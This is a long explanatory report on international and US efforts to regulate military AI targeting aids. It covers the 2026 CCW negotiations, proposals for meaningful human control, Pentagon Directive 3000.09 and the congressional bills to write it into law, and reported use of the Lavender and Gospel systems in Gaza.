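In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) follows the negotiations almost hour by hour. He writes for a newsletter that openly favours a treaty, but the changes in wording he records are clear without his commentary. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a binding protocol. On Friday, the text on the screen referred to a "framework protocol", which few delegates could explain. At about two on Saturday morning, the proposal was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

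The experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states will decide only after the drafting whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss presidency called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

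The three mandates give the Swiss some support. The experts' task has grown from "possible measures" in 2021 to "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and now to the instrument itself. This progress is real but very slow. The 2021 mandate already used the verb "elaborate", and decisions still require consensus, so Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol in 2028 as easily as in 2026. The talks create no duty that an army could breach until a text enters into force. Even then, the CCW has no inspectors to look for breaches.

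Løvold concludes that states serious about binding rules must now pursue them outside the CCW. Governments have done this before, negotiating the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions after talks in the CCW disappointed them. Such a treaty would not need consent from the United States or Russia, but it would not bind them. Amoroso and colleagues also warn that some states are now withdrawing from the mine ban.

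### Who wants binding rules, and who rejects the word "meaningful"

Many states besides the seven that proposed the protocol favored a binding instrument. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published midway through the conference, put the number of supporters at 98. JURIST describes the 98 more cautiously, as states that support a binding instrument or are open to negotiating one. Most governments at the conference held that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions.

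CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) blames the weaker outcome on big arms producers, naming the United States, Russia and Israel. Their reasons differ. The United States prefers voluntary norms, and refers to "appropriate levels of human judgment" where others refer to control. In 2018 it told the expert group that the aim should be machines that carry out their commanders' intentions, which more manual control does not always achieve. For example, a self-steering missile may well hit the intended building more reliably than a bomb aimed by eye.

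Russia maintains that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. In papers for the talks, it has argued that "meaningful human control" has little to do with law and politicises the discussion. Russia doesn't deny that people should control weapons, but it has argued in these papers that each state should choose its own methods of control.

The vagueness of "meaningful human control" is a problem whoever raises it. An officer cannot tell from the word "meaningful" whether five minutes with a target folder is enough, and a soldier accused of breaking the rule could fairly ask what it had required.

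Supporters can answer that the law of war already depends on words such as "feasible" and "excessive", which lawyers apply case by case. But those words have decades of manuals and some court judgments behind them. Without such a record for "meaningful", the standard may come from military practice, which can change over time. Air-defence crews, for example, have gone from actively controlling their weapons to mostly supervising them. A court that relied on current practice might find very limited supervision "meaningful".

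A treaty can state the aim of meaningful human control in general words and then limit the types of target, the area and the duration, as the ICRC proposes for autonomous weapons. For decision aids, the equivalent would be rules that give operators separate evidence, time to decide and the right to refuse a recommendation. The American alternative, an "appropriate" level of human judgment, is no more precise. An army could argue that the appropriate level in some situation is almost none, whereas "meaningful" at least excludes control that exists only on paper.

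### Three diplomatic routes for decision aids

In June 2025, Blanchard and Bruun of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) asked whether states should handle decision aids together with autonomous weapons. The foreign ministries of the Netherlands, Sweden and Switzerland funded the work. Blanchard and Bruun found that both technologies raise concerns about how far people may rely on a machine to meet their legal obligations. For autonomous weapons, the issue is whether users can foresee and control the effects of the weapon's force, while for decision aids it is the risk that users rely too heavily on the output when they make legal assessments. Decision aids also raise questions outside the law of war, including under human rights law.

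Blanchard and Bruun set out three options:

- **Add decision aids to the talks on autonomous weapons.** Diplomats could build on more than a decade of argument about humans and machines. They would also have to reopen a definition that took them three years to agree, in a forum where one objection is enough to stop them.
- **Start a separate process.** It could concentrate on over-reliance, workload and the earlier stages of targeting, and its founders could choose a voting rule other than consensus. It would begin with no draft text and no guarantee that the main military powers would attend.
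- **Take no specific approach.** States would leave the subject to existing law and to broader discussions of military AI. This is the easiest course, and the least likely to produce a rule written for the reviewer of a target list.

The SIPRI paper argues that the evidence could justify any of these, and that the choice will depend on political will. It recommends that states consider whether a dedicated process is needed, draw on the lessons of the weapons debate, and commission research on what that debate has missed. The CCW route looks worse after the November 2026 outcome than it did when the paper was written, because two more years of drafting on a narrower subject leave little room for a second subject.

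### Extended meaningful human control

Amoroso and colleagues adapt the ICRC's requirement for autonomous weapons to software that advises. They think the danger of a decision aid is that it distorts what people believe about the situation. Under their "extended" meaningful human control, decision-makers must be able to assess whether the system has perceived the world correctly, form a considered judgement about its recommendation, evaluate the likely effects of acting on it, and filter out what they should not use.

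For the warehouse, this means the officer can at least look at the drone footage as well as the label "rocket store", has some way to find out who is inside, and can take the building off the list.

They propose three measures to make this possible. One is to design the software around human limits, with uncluttered screens and deliberate pauses where the stakes are high, as the ICRC also advises. The software could also warn users when they are likely to rely on it too much.

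Armies should also decide in advance who is responsible for what, from design through to operations. Otherwise, operators have an incentive to accept the machine's recommendations, because they can blame the machine if a recommendation is bad but take the blame themselves if an override goes wrong.

The last measure is training, which Amoroso and colleagues think should teach users "reflective skepticism" as well as how to operate the system. Users arrive with beliefs formed by marketing, and may more readily accept advice that confirms what they already suspected.

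Amoroso and colleagues accept that these measures take time. They give the example of nuclear early warning, where AI might detect a launch sooner and give leaders longer to think. But even a very accurate system can raise a false alarm, and checking the alarm may take all the time the system saved.

The words "in a position to" are the most useful part of the proposal because they concern the conditions an army creates rather than one analyst's state of mind. Someone who knew that twenty analysts had cleared 6,700 names in two hours could conclude that the necessary conditions were missing, without proving that any particular analyst was careless. But that person would need the staffing records, which are usually secret, and the proposal gives outsiders no right to see them.

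Amoroso and colleagues would like a binding treaty that covers military AI beyond autonomous weapons. They consider the diplomatic climate poor, so they propose national doctrine and legal manuals as a second-best option. These might in time develop into customary law or prepare the way for a consensus, and a manual can reach officers much sooner than a treaty.

### Command instead of control

Another proposal replaces "control" with "command". In 2023 the Australian researcher Kate Devitt used the phrase "meaningful human command" for cases where a machine acts too fast, or over too long a period, for anyone to supervise. A commander would approve an "advance control directive" before deployment. Devitt models it on the advance care directives in which patients decide about future medical treatment. The commander does the slow, deliberate part of the decision-making beforehand and stays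 responsible for what the directive authorises.

The idea suits the way armies work, since commanders already give subordinates limits and intentions without watching every action. For decision aids, it also puts responsibility on the senior officer who chooses the threshold, the number of reviewers and the daily pace, whereas a narrow idea of control tends to focus attention on the most junior person at the screen.

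However, a directive written before deployment cannot provide the verification that Article 57 requires for each target. Command therefore supplements the reviewer's work but can't replace it. If "command" were used to justify skipping that work, the new term would permit the same empty approval that the NGO Article 36 objected to in 2013.

### Non-binding texts that do cover decision aids

Governments have been more willing to discuss decision aids when the result is not binding. The US-led Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, from November 2023, explicitly covers decision-support systems as well as weapons. The more than fifty states that have endorsed it say they should train the people who use or approve such systems to understand the systems' limits and to reduce automation bias. This addresses the reviewer's problem more directly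 than the CCW's definition does. But the commitment is political, the declaration provides for no inspections, and a government can withdraw without anyone else's consent.

The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits also deal with military AI as a whole. The 2024 summit in Seoul produced a "Blueprint for Action", likewise non-binding. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted Resolution 79/239 on AI in the military domain, which asked the Secretary-General to gather views. The ICRC's submission on rubber-stamping was one reply. *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026) describes a new forum on the subject that UN discussions added in 2026. Diplomats now have a place to discuss targeting aids, but no mandate to write binding rules.

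## US Directive 3000.09 and the bills to make it law

Without a treaty, the most detailed rules on human control for American forces are the Department of Defense's own. The department first issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The directive covers weapons that can select or home in on targets with some independence, and it contains much less guidance for an officer reviewing a list of machine-generated target nominations. In June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered another rewrite, and within days a Senate committee voted to put much of the directive into law.

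### What the directive requires of a weapon

Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that people must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate by itself. The phrase does not require manual control or a human in the loop. For example, if a commander has good evidence that the only vehicles in a valley are enemy tanks, the decision to release a weapon to search for tanks there may involve enough human judgment, even though the weapon has not yet found any.

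The requirement applies to how these weapons are designed. The directive also requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates one to use "appropriate care" and to follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. Most of these rules would bind them even without the directive.

The directive defines autonomous weapons in the usual way, by what they can do once activated, and includes those that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not. A missile fired at four tanks crossing a bridge is therefore semi-autonomous, while the same missile set to hit any tank of a given model in the area is autonomous.

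The directive defines autonomous weapons by what they can do and semi-autonomous weapons by what people intend them to do, so some weapons fit both definitions. The July 2026 Just Security article *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and are semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The classification determines whether senior officials have to review a weapon.

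### Senior review, testing and waivers

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A second approval is required before the weapon enters service, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. The weapon must also stay within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off the engagement or request more input from the operator. Before the second approval, the training and screens must be shown to work, and lawyers must complete a full legal review. A substantial change to the algorithms, the mission or the intended targets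 requires a new review.

Semi-autonomous weapons with no intended autonomous mode are exempt from this review. The exemption also covers supervised autonomous systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or drones, and autonomous weapons that apply non-lethal, non-kinetic force, as long as they act only against equipment. The exemption for defensive systems is easy to justify, since no crew could approve each shot at a salvo of incoming missiles. An autonomous weapon meant to attack people needs the review unless the department waives it.

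The review may have had little practical use in its early years. In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. The outlet suggested that either nobody had proposed a weapon that qualified or any such weapon had received a waiver.

The testing duties also cover semi-autonomous weapons. Testers must try each system under realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, look for unexpected behaviour, and test again after changes. The directive's definition of failure includes human error and "faulty human-machine interaction", so if a confusing display misleads an operator, that counts as a system failure. However, the department has to reduce unintended engagements only to "acceptable levels", rather than as far as possible, and the directive gives no figure for these levels.

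The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the testing duties or the basic requirement of human judgment, so on a plain reading both still apply after a waiver. This offers little protection against the deputy secretary, since a deputy secretary also approved the directive itself.

### When software recommends and a person fires

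Directive 3000.09 may not cover a program that only ranks possible targets, such as one that puts a suspected rocket warehouse at the top of an analyst's list before an officer approves the strike and a pilot drops a bomb. The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems". The Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, on which the directive relies, describes a weapon system as one or more weapons together with the related equipment, people and services needed for self-sufficiency. A program that only sends a list to a screen is not obviously part of such a system. If it isn't, the directive does not require anyone to submit it for senior review, test it against a deceptive enemy, or show that its users have time to disagree with it.

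Whether the directive applies to the strike depends on the type of bomb. A bomb that steers itself to its target is arguably a semi-autonomous weapon, so the officer who authorises its use must take appropriate care. The directive excludes laser-guided bombs, which it classes as manually guided. But the type of bomb does not affect whether anyone checked what was in the warehouse.

The directive treats software built into a weapon differently. It lists "cuing potential targets to operators" and prioritising targets among the functions of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the army installed its ranking program in the fire-control system of a missile battery, the program would have to meet the testing requirements, and its display would have to be readily understandable to trained operators. It would still not need senior review as long as the operator chose the targets.

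The Washington think tank CSIS argues in *Defining Autonomy* that software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. This would close much of the gap, although a developer could reply that its product only makes recommendations.

The department's five ethical principles for AI, which it adopted in 2020 and reprinted in the directive, do cover decision aids. They call for personnel to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment and care" when they use AI. But they include no procedure for approving a targeting aid or taking it out of service. In this example, the officer's duty to verify the warehouse comes from the law of armed conflict, and the directive adds almost nothing to that duty.

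### "Judgment", "control" or "involvement"

DiNapoli identifies a regulatory gap around AI in target development and wants the department to adopt a standard of meaningful human control. The standard would cover developing and selecting targets as well as engaging them. Under his proposal, the department would also stop describing its systems by whether a human is "in" or "on" the loop.

He objects to the phrase partly because nobody can say where the loop is. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The phrase also sets no standard for the quality of a person's involvement. It encourages policymakers to add a human at the last step and neglect what people did earlier, when they designed the system. Officials have used it in ways that are hard to reconcile. In 2021 a colonel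 working on defences against small drones told reporters that "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". By 2024 the department's AI chief, Craig Martell, doubted that it was still possible to have a human in the loop for every autonomous decision.

DiNapoli would establish control in various ways at stages from development to use in the field. His view that the department already does something like this is more plausible for autonomous weapons, which three senior officials must examine, than for a program that produces lists of names.

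The main argument for the existing wording is that different weapons need different amounts of supervision. The US government told the UN talks in 2018 that no fixed level of human judgment suits every context, and that the right level can differ even between functions of the same weapon. The US also had a diplomatic reason to keep the phrase. CNAS (2023), another Washington think tank, called "appropriate levels of human judgment" a centrepiece of the American position at the UN, and thought that changing it would have been very significant.

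The argument shows that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon, but not that the department should leave the levels unwritten. The department could require separate evidence for each person on a nomination list and still let a missile battery fire by itself.

Britain's wording is closer to the campaigners'. In its 2022 policy paper *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, the Ministry of Defence opposed systems that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" throughout their lifecycle. "Involvement" is a weaker requirement than "control", and the ministry accepts that people can meet it by setting a system's limits in advance. However, the ministry's 2024 rules on dependable AI, JSP 936, have a wider scope than the American directive because they apply to AI across defence, including decision aids. They are also internal policy, which the ministry can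 change.

NATO's members agreed on principles of responsible use in their 2021 AI strategy. The principles cover military AI in general and call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care", much like the Pentagon's 2020 principles. NATO's targeting doctrine also requires the attacker to positively identify a target, whether an analyst or a program found it. Neither document sets a minimum time or amount of evidence for reviewing a machine's nomination, and NATO relies on each member to apply both to its own forces.

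### A policy the department can rewrite

Directive 3000.09 binds only the Department of Defense. Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, in *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, points out that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones abroad. Superiors can enforce it inside the department through approvals, orders and discipline. It gives people outside the department no right to sue, and American courts are reluctant to review decisions made in combat. Some AI suppliers have contracts that cite the directive, but the department can still amend it.

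A law passed in 2023 requires the defense secretary to notify the congressional defense committees within 30 days of any change to the directive and to explain the change. Another law requires a yearly report to Congress, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defense act for fiscal 2026 also has a provision on waivers for autonomous weapons, which the Institute for Law & AI lists among the act's notable AI measures. Neither the notices nor the yearly reports have to cover decision aids used with ordinary weapons.

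The department's priorities shifted on January 9, 2026, when it issued three memoranda. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a briefing for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes them as setting an "AI-first" agenda at wartime speed. In the AI strategy memorandum, which treated oversight steps as "blockers", Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave officials 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's AI contracts. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, takes the order to imply that the department would reassess its earlier restraints. The order also led to a clash with Anthropic, which refused to drop two of its use restrictions.

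A use that breaks Directive 3000.09 but no statute or treaty is arguably still lawful. A supplier that has agreed to any lawful use would then have no ground to object, unless its contract separately requires the department to follow the directive.

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on 5 June, Trump ordered the department to rewrite the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year after that. The new version must fit the memorandum's general policy, which requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor them and take corrective action. The policy also calls for contract terms or other means to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system on which troops depend. Agencies must end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly violate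 the policy, although they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security and its associated guidance. DiNapoli quotes a rule from that guidance that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from decisions on using nuclear weapons. The rescission appears to have ended that rule.

Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the department would do to reduce the danger if a rapid update to the directive sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). No new version appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline. The department may have missed the deadline, or it may have revised the directive without publishing it, since the law requires it to notify only the committees.

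### The Senate bills

Members of Congress, mostly Democrats, introduced several bills on military AI in the weeks around Trump's order. The Senate Armed Services Committee included two of them in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill, with the agreement of its Republican majority.

Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed wrote the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, the bill that supplied most of the text. The act would make it US policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, while ensuring "continuous and rigorous human oversight". The defense secretary would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment" and consistently monitor autonomous weapons that use AI.

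The bill's two levels sort systems by risk, and neither specifies what a person has to do. A Level 1 weapon poses little or no risk to life if it fails, and a Level 2 weapon poses a moderate to high risk. An "artificial intelligence capability", which the bill does not define, is Level 2 if the software uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its assigned mission. The Level 2 criteria for these capabilities do not include danger to civilians, although the bill gives reducing civilian harm as one purpose of the sorting.

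The bill only partly covers decision aids. Its review before development would have to confirm that analysts, as well as commanders and operators, can exercise judgment over the use of force. The directive doesn't mention analysts, who are often the first people to see a target nominated by a machine. But the bill also copies the directive's exception for systems "that are not weapon systems", which could exclude the software that the words "artificial intelligence capability" bring in. The drafting is muddled, because this exception appears in a list that is supposed to contain only categories of autonomous weapon. A Pentagon lawyer could plausibly argue that a targeting aid is exempt from the review.

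Other exceptions cover mines, unarmed platforms and supervised defences against incoming attacks. The secretary could also exempt a weapon that nobody continuously monitors, after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless a defence committee objected within 30 days. The objection might have political but not legal force, because the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot veto executive decisions without passing a law. The bill would have one under secretary verify each system, consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs before fielding, whereas the directive requires three officials to agree. An under secretary could also temporarily waive the updated legal review for a system sent to a conflict.

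Three prohibitions apply even to the exempt systems, unless another statute provides otherwise. The secretary could not use AI or autonomy for the decision to launch a nuclear weapon, or to monitor or target people in the United States without a warrant, with an exception for activities that follow existing law. The secretary also could not use autonomous weapons for lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The headline of Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) makes this last prohibition sound stronger than it is. A weapon that selects and kills targets by itself would remain legal if somebody had exercised an "appropriate" amount of judgment. The prohibition also would not cover a program that nominates targets for a pilot.

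Senator Mark Kelly's *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026* is more specific about what people must be able to do. It defines ultimate human responsibility as the ability "to exercise informed human agency", which means understanding the operational context, supervising or stopping the use of force, and ensuring compliance with the law. The duty covers any "autonomous weapon system or artificial intelligence capability". Several of the design requirements apply only "when appropriate given system design". This qualification is broad, because the people who choose the design would also choose how much of the duty applies.

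Kelly's bill contains two provisions that would help anyone checking a targeting aid. One requires systems to record target selection data, decision logic and operators' actions in enough detail for later review. The other sets up a central repository of incidents, modelled on aviation safety reporting. It would include cases where an AI capability selected a target against the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody attacked the target. The repository could therefore record every bad nomination that a reviewer caught, and an army could begin to learn its system's error rate from these records. Congress would receive the findings in classified briefings, so the public would probably not see them.

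According to Liang, the committee's draft combines the Coons–Reed text with substantial parts of Kelly's bill, including the records, the repository and the duty of ultimate human responsibility. It extends the nuclear ban to a weapon's detonation but leaves out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting. The Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds, would do much of the checking.

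The two bills reviewed here contain no penalty, no right to sue and no automatic loss of funding. Enforcement would depend on reports to the defense committees, which can hold hearings or restrict funding in a later year. A statute would still be firmer than the directive in one respect, because a defense secretary could not repeal it.

### The House version and the outcome by December

The House of Representatives drafted the clearest language on decision aids. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes a passage in the House draft on AI systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence operational decisions" about the use of force. The passage expressly includes software for target development, matching weapons to targets and recommending an engagement, so it would clearly cover the warehouse program. However, it only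 directs the Pentagon to establish or revise guidelines for such systems. Liang describes the House bill as less detailed than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon.

A final act could combine the House bill's scope with the Senate bill's duties, or just as easily the Senate bill's doubtful coverage with the House bill's deference. The second combination would leave targeting aids about as free of specific rules as they were before.

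The Senate committee formally reported its bill on 16 June, and the House passed its own on 22 July. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on both. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that the House and Senate had released differing versions that day. The two chambers had not yet passed the same text and sent it to the president, so the June proposals on human judgment were not yet binding.

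## Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-documented case of an army using software to recommend targets in bulk while people formally approved each one. The war began after 7 October 2023, when fighters led by Hamas, which governed Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israeli strikes killed more than 15,000 Palestinians in the next two months, according to the Gazan health ministry, which does not separate civilians from fighters. Much of what outsiders know about the software comes from intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. The Israeli military disputes much of their testimony.

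### Buildings, people and an alert

The Gospel ("Habsora" in Hebrew) recommends buildings and other structures as targets. According to a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, it comprises hundreds of predictive algorithms that draw on intercepted calls, satellite images and social networks. One algorithm searched satellite photographs for a fabric that Hamas used to hide digging for buried rockets. An analyst vets each recommendation, and a senior officer then adds it to the target bank, the army's store of approved targets. According to +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023), the Gospel also recommended the private homes of suspected junior fighters.

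Six intelligence officers told +972 Magazine, in *‘Lavender’* (2024), that the system gave almost every resident of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 for the likelihood of belonging to the armed wing of Hamas or of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Developers trained Lavender on data about known members, and it searched for the same traits in everyone else. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, lists traits that such a machine could use, including frequent changes of phone or address and membership of a WhatsApp group with a known militant. Officers chose the rating above which a person became a potential target.

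"Where's Daddy?" was one of several programs that tracked people on the list and alerted an officer when one of them entered his family home. The officers said the army preferred to strike there because a home was the easiest place to find someone. The army could therefore strike a man at home after a Lavender rating, one human check, and an alert that he had arrived.

Unit 8200 considered hiring the American firm Palantir but decided to build its own software. These tools do not seem to have been subject to any outside developer's restrictions on use, although the military also bought commercial cloud services.

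### What the officers described

About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected and found that the system was right about their links to Hamas in 90% of cases. The army then approved its sweeping use, according to the officers. The 90% is the share of flagged people who were flagged correctly, unlike the seller's figure in the invented city.

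The figure may still understate the errors. It held only for the threshold in use at the time, and a senior officer called B. said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". One source said the training data included civil defence workers, so a link to Hamas did not always mean membership of its armed wing. B. said most of Lavender's mistakes arose when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the air force then bombed whoever was carrying it. A check of whether the named people belonged to Hamas might not have caught these mistakes.

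At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. A commentary from the Lieber Institute treats this as the minimum number of target recommendations in the first six weeks, but B. said the number kept changing with the threshold. The figure does not measure how many people officers approved as targets or pilots attacked. If 10% of the 37,000 were marked by mistake, that would be 3,700 people.

For suspected junior fighters, the officers said, the only required identity check was confirming that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A reviewer could confirm this by listening to a voice on the phone. The check could catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a man who was wrongly flagged. Reviewers did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. B. said he had "zero added value as a human" and spent about 20 seconds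 on each of the dozens of targets he handled a day.

The officers also said they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on a junior fighter, and that the army several times accepted more than 100 civilian deaths to kill a senior commander. For junior fighters they used unguided bombs, which were cheaper and usually brought down the whole house.

Their accounts do not entirely agree. B. recalled that the limit fell from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. A second officer said the high limit applied for most of the time he served. A third said the mass bombing of junior fighters lasted only a week or two and stopped mainly to save munitions, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. The officers may have worked in different places under different rules.

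### The military's reply

In its full statement, published in The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military says it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. It describes Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources on members of armed groups, and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It says its directives require an analyst to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions and the directives' further restrictions.

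The military also says that it assesses the expected military advantage and civilian harm individually for each target, and that it does not strike when the harm would be excessive. Commanders make this judgment on the information they have beforehand. The military describes unguided bombs as standard weapons that trained pilots can drop very precisely, and says most of the munitions used were guided. It accuses Hamas of using civilians as human shields and placing fighters in homes, hospitals and schools. It says it examines exceptional incidents, and it rejects the claim of "any policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes".

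Much of this could be true even if the officers are telling the truth. They say that staff treated the list as if it legally authorised an attack, but they do not claim that it did. A directive requiring an independent examination does not prove that every unit carried one out.

The army's denial that it uses predictive software is harder to accept. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's AI centre, "Col. Yoav", described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold", he said. This is prediction in the ordinary sense of the word, though he also said that people make the final decisions.

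### What later reporting confirmed and corrected

The strongest later evidence comes from the New York Times, whose reporters interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials and reviewed dozens of military records. In *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, Kingsley (2024) reports that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in each strike, even against the lowest-ranking fighters. The military acknowledged that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack, and maintained that its forces had followed the law.

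The investigation partly supports each side's account of Lavender. Sixteen soldiers and officials said Israel kept databases of suspected militants' phone numbers and addresses, one of them code-named Lavender, which is close to the military's description. Three officers said some units counted a man as a confirmed militant simply because Lavender listed him. In other units, officers confirmed a target only after overhearing him discuss his role in the armed wing. The military denied that relying on the list was policy and said superiors would have overruled any analyst who did so. This variation between units is an important correction to the 2024 article, which describes a single protocol for junior suspects.

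The Washington Post's sources confirmed that Lavender scored people. They said that validating a prediction originally required two pieces of human-derived intelligence, and that the army cut this to one at the start of the war. Vetting a recommendation from Lavender or the Gospel took from three minutes to five hours. One soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's predictions, and another person said that at times the only check was whether the target was a man. These accounts support the earlier testimony, although the two groups of anonymous sources may overlap because they come from the same small profession. The military told the Post that its tools had, if anything, reduced civilian harm.

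Some reviewers did check what the output was based on. In 2025 the Associated Press reported that officers had caught software misidentifying a list of high-school students taking exams as a list of possible militants. The error could have put about 1,000 teenagers under suspicion.

The dispute returned in late 2026 with a documentary called *NAZA*. Refusenik's *Israeli Whistleblowers Expose the Machinery of Algorithmic Slaughter* (2026), a partisan account, reports that 24 intelligence personnel describe automated targeting and civilian death quotas approved in advance. It also reports that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu is demanding criminal indictments. The military's response, in The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI*, has hardly changed since 2024. The military also complained that nobody had shared the film with it. If most of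 the 24 witnesses are new, it is less likely that a few disgruntled officers made the practice up, but their testimony can't show how common it was.

Legal scholars have drawn firmer conclusions. *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, presents an analysis finding that Lavender breaches the law of armed conflict. But *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims unless the military gives them access to its systems. No inquiry appears to have published an examination of the software or its logs, so nobody outside the military can tell how many units relied on Lavender alone, for how long, or how many people died as a result.

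### Real review under each account

The table applies the conditions of real review to the practice described by the critical witnesses and to the military's own account.

| Condition | If the witnesses are right | If the military is right |
|---|---|---|
| Separate evidence | Reviewers checked the target's sex and did not have to open the raw intelligence | An analyst examines every target independently |
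| Time | About 20 seconds for a junior suspect | No minimum stated |
| Training | Some soldiers knew the tools poorly | Highly trained people decide |
| Authority to refuse | Staff were to treat Lavender's result much like an order, and superiors demanded more targets | Analysts can reject a target, and superiors overrule anyone who relies on the list alone |
| Answering for the result | Reviews after strikes rarely counted the civilians killed | The army examines exceptional incidents |

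If the witnesses are right, every condition failed in at least some units. The military's account, if correct, means that the most important condition held, because an analyst who examines a target independently can catch the software's errors. That account is weaker on whether analysts had enough time and were free to refuse. Five officers told the New York Times that superiors encouraged many of their colleagues to propose a certain number of targets each day.

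The assurance about superiors also holds only if they know where a recommendation came from. A former senior official told the Washington Post that reports to commanders did not distinguish algorithmic findings from human ones. If a report did not mention Lavender, a superior would have little basis for overruling an analyst for relying on it.

The army could perhaps have reviewed suspects more slowly. The Post reported that the "target factory" had about 300 soldiers. If all of them could have reviewed suspects, spending an hour on each of 37,000 names would have taken about 15 eight-hour shifts. It would have taken longer in practice, because they had other work, including the Gospel's recommendations, and the army feared a wider war. But these junior suspects were at home with their families when the bombs fell, and many posed no immediate threat, so most of the time pressure was what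 Amoroso and colleagues call induced.

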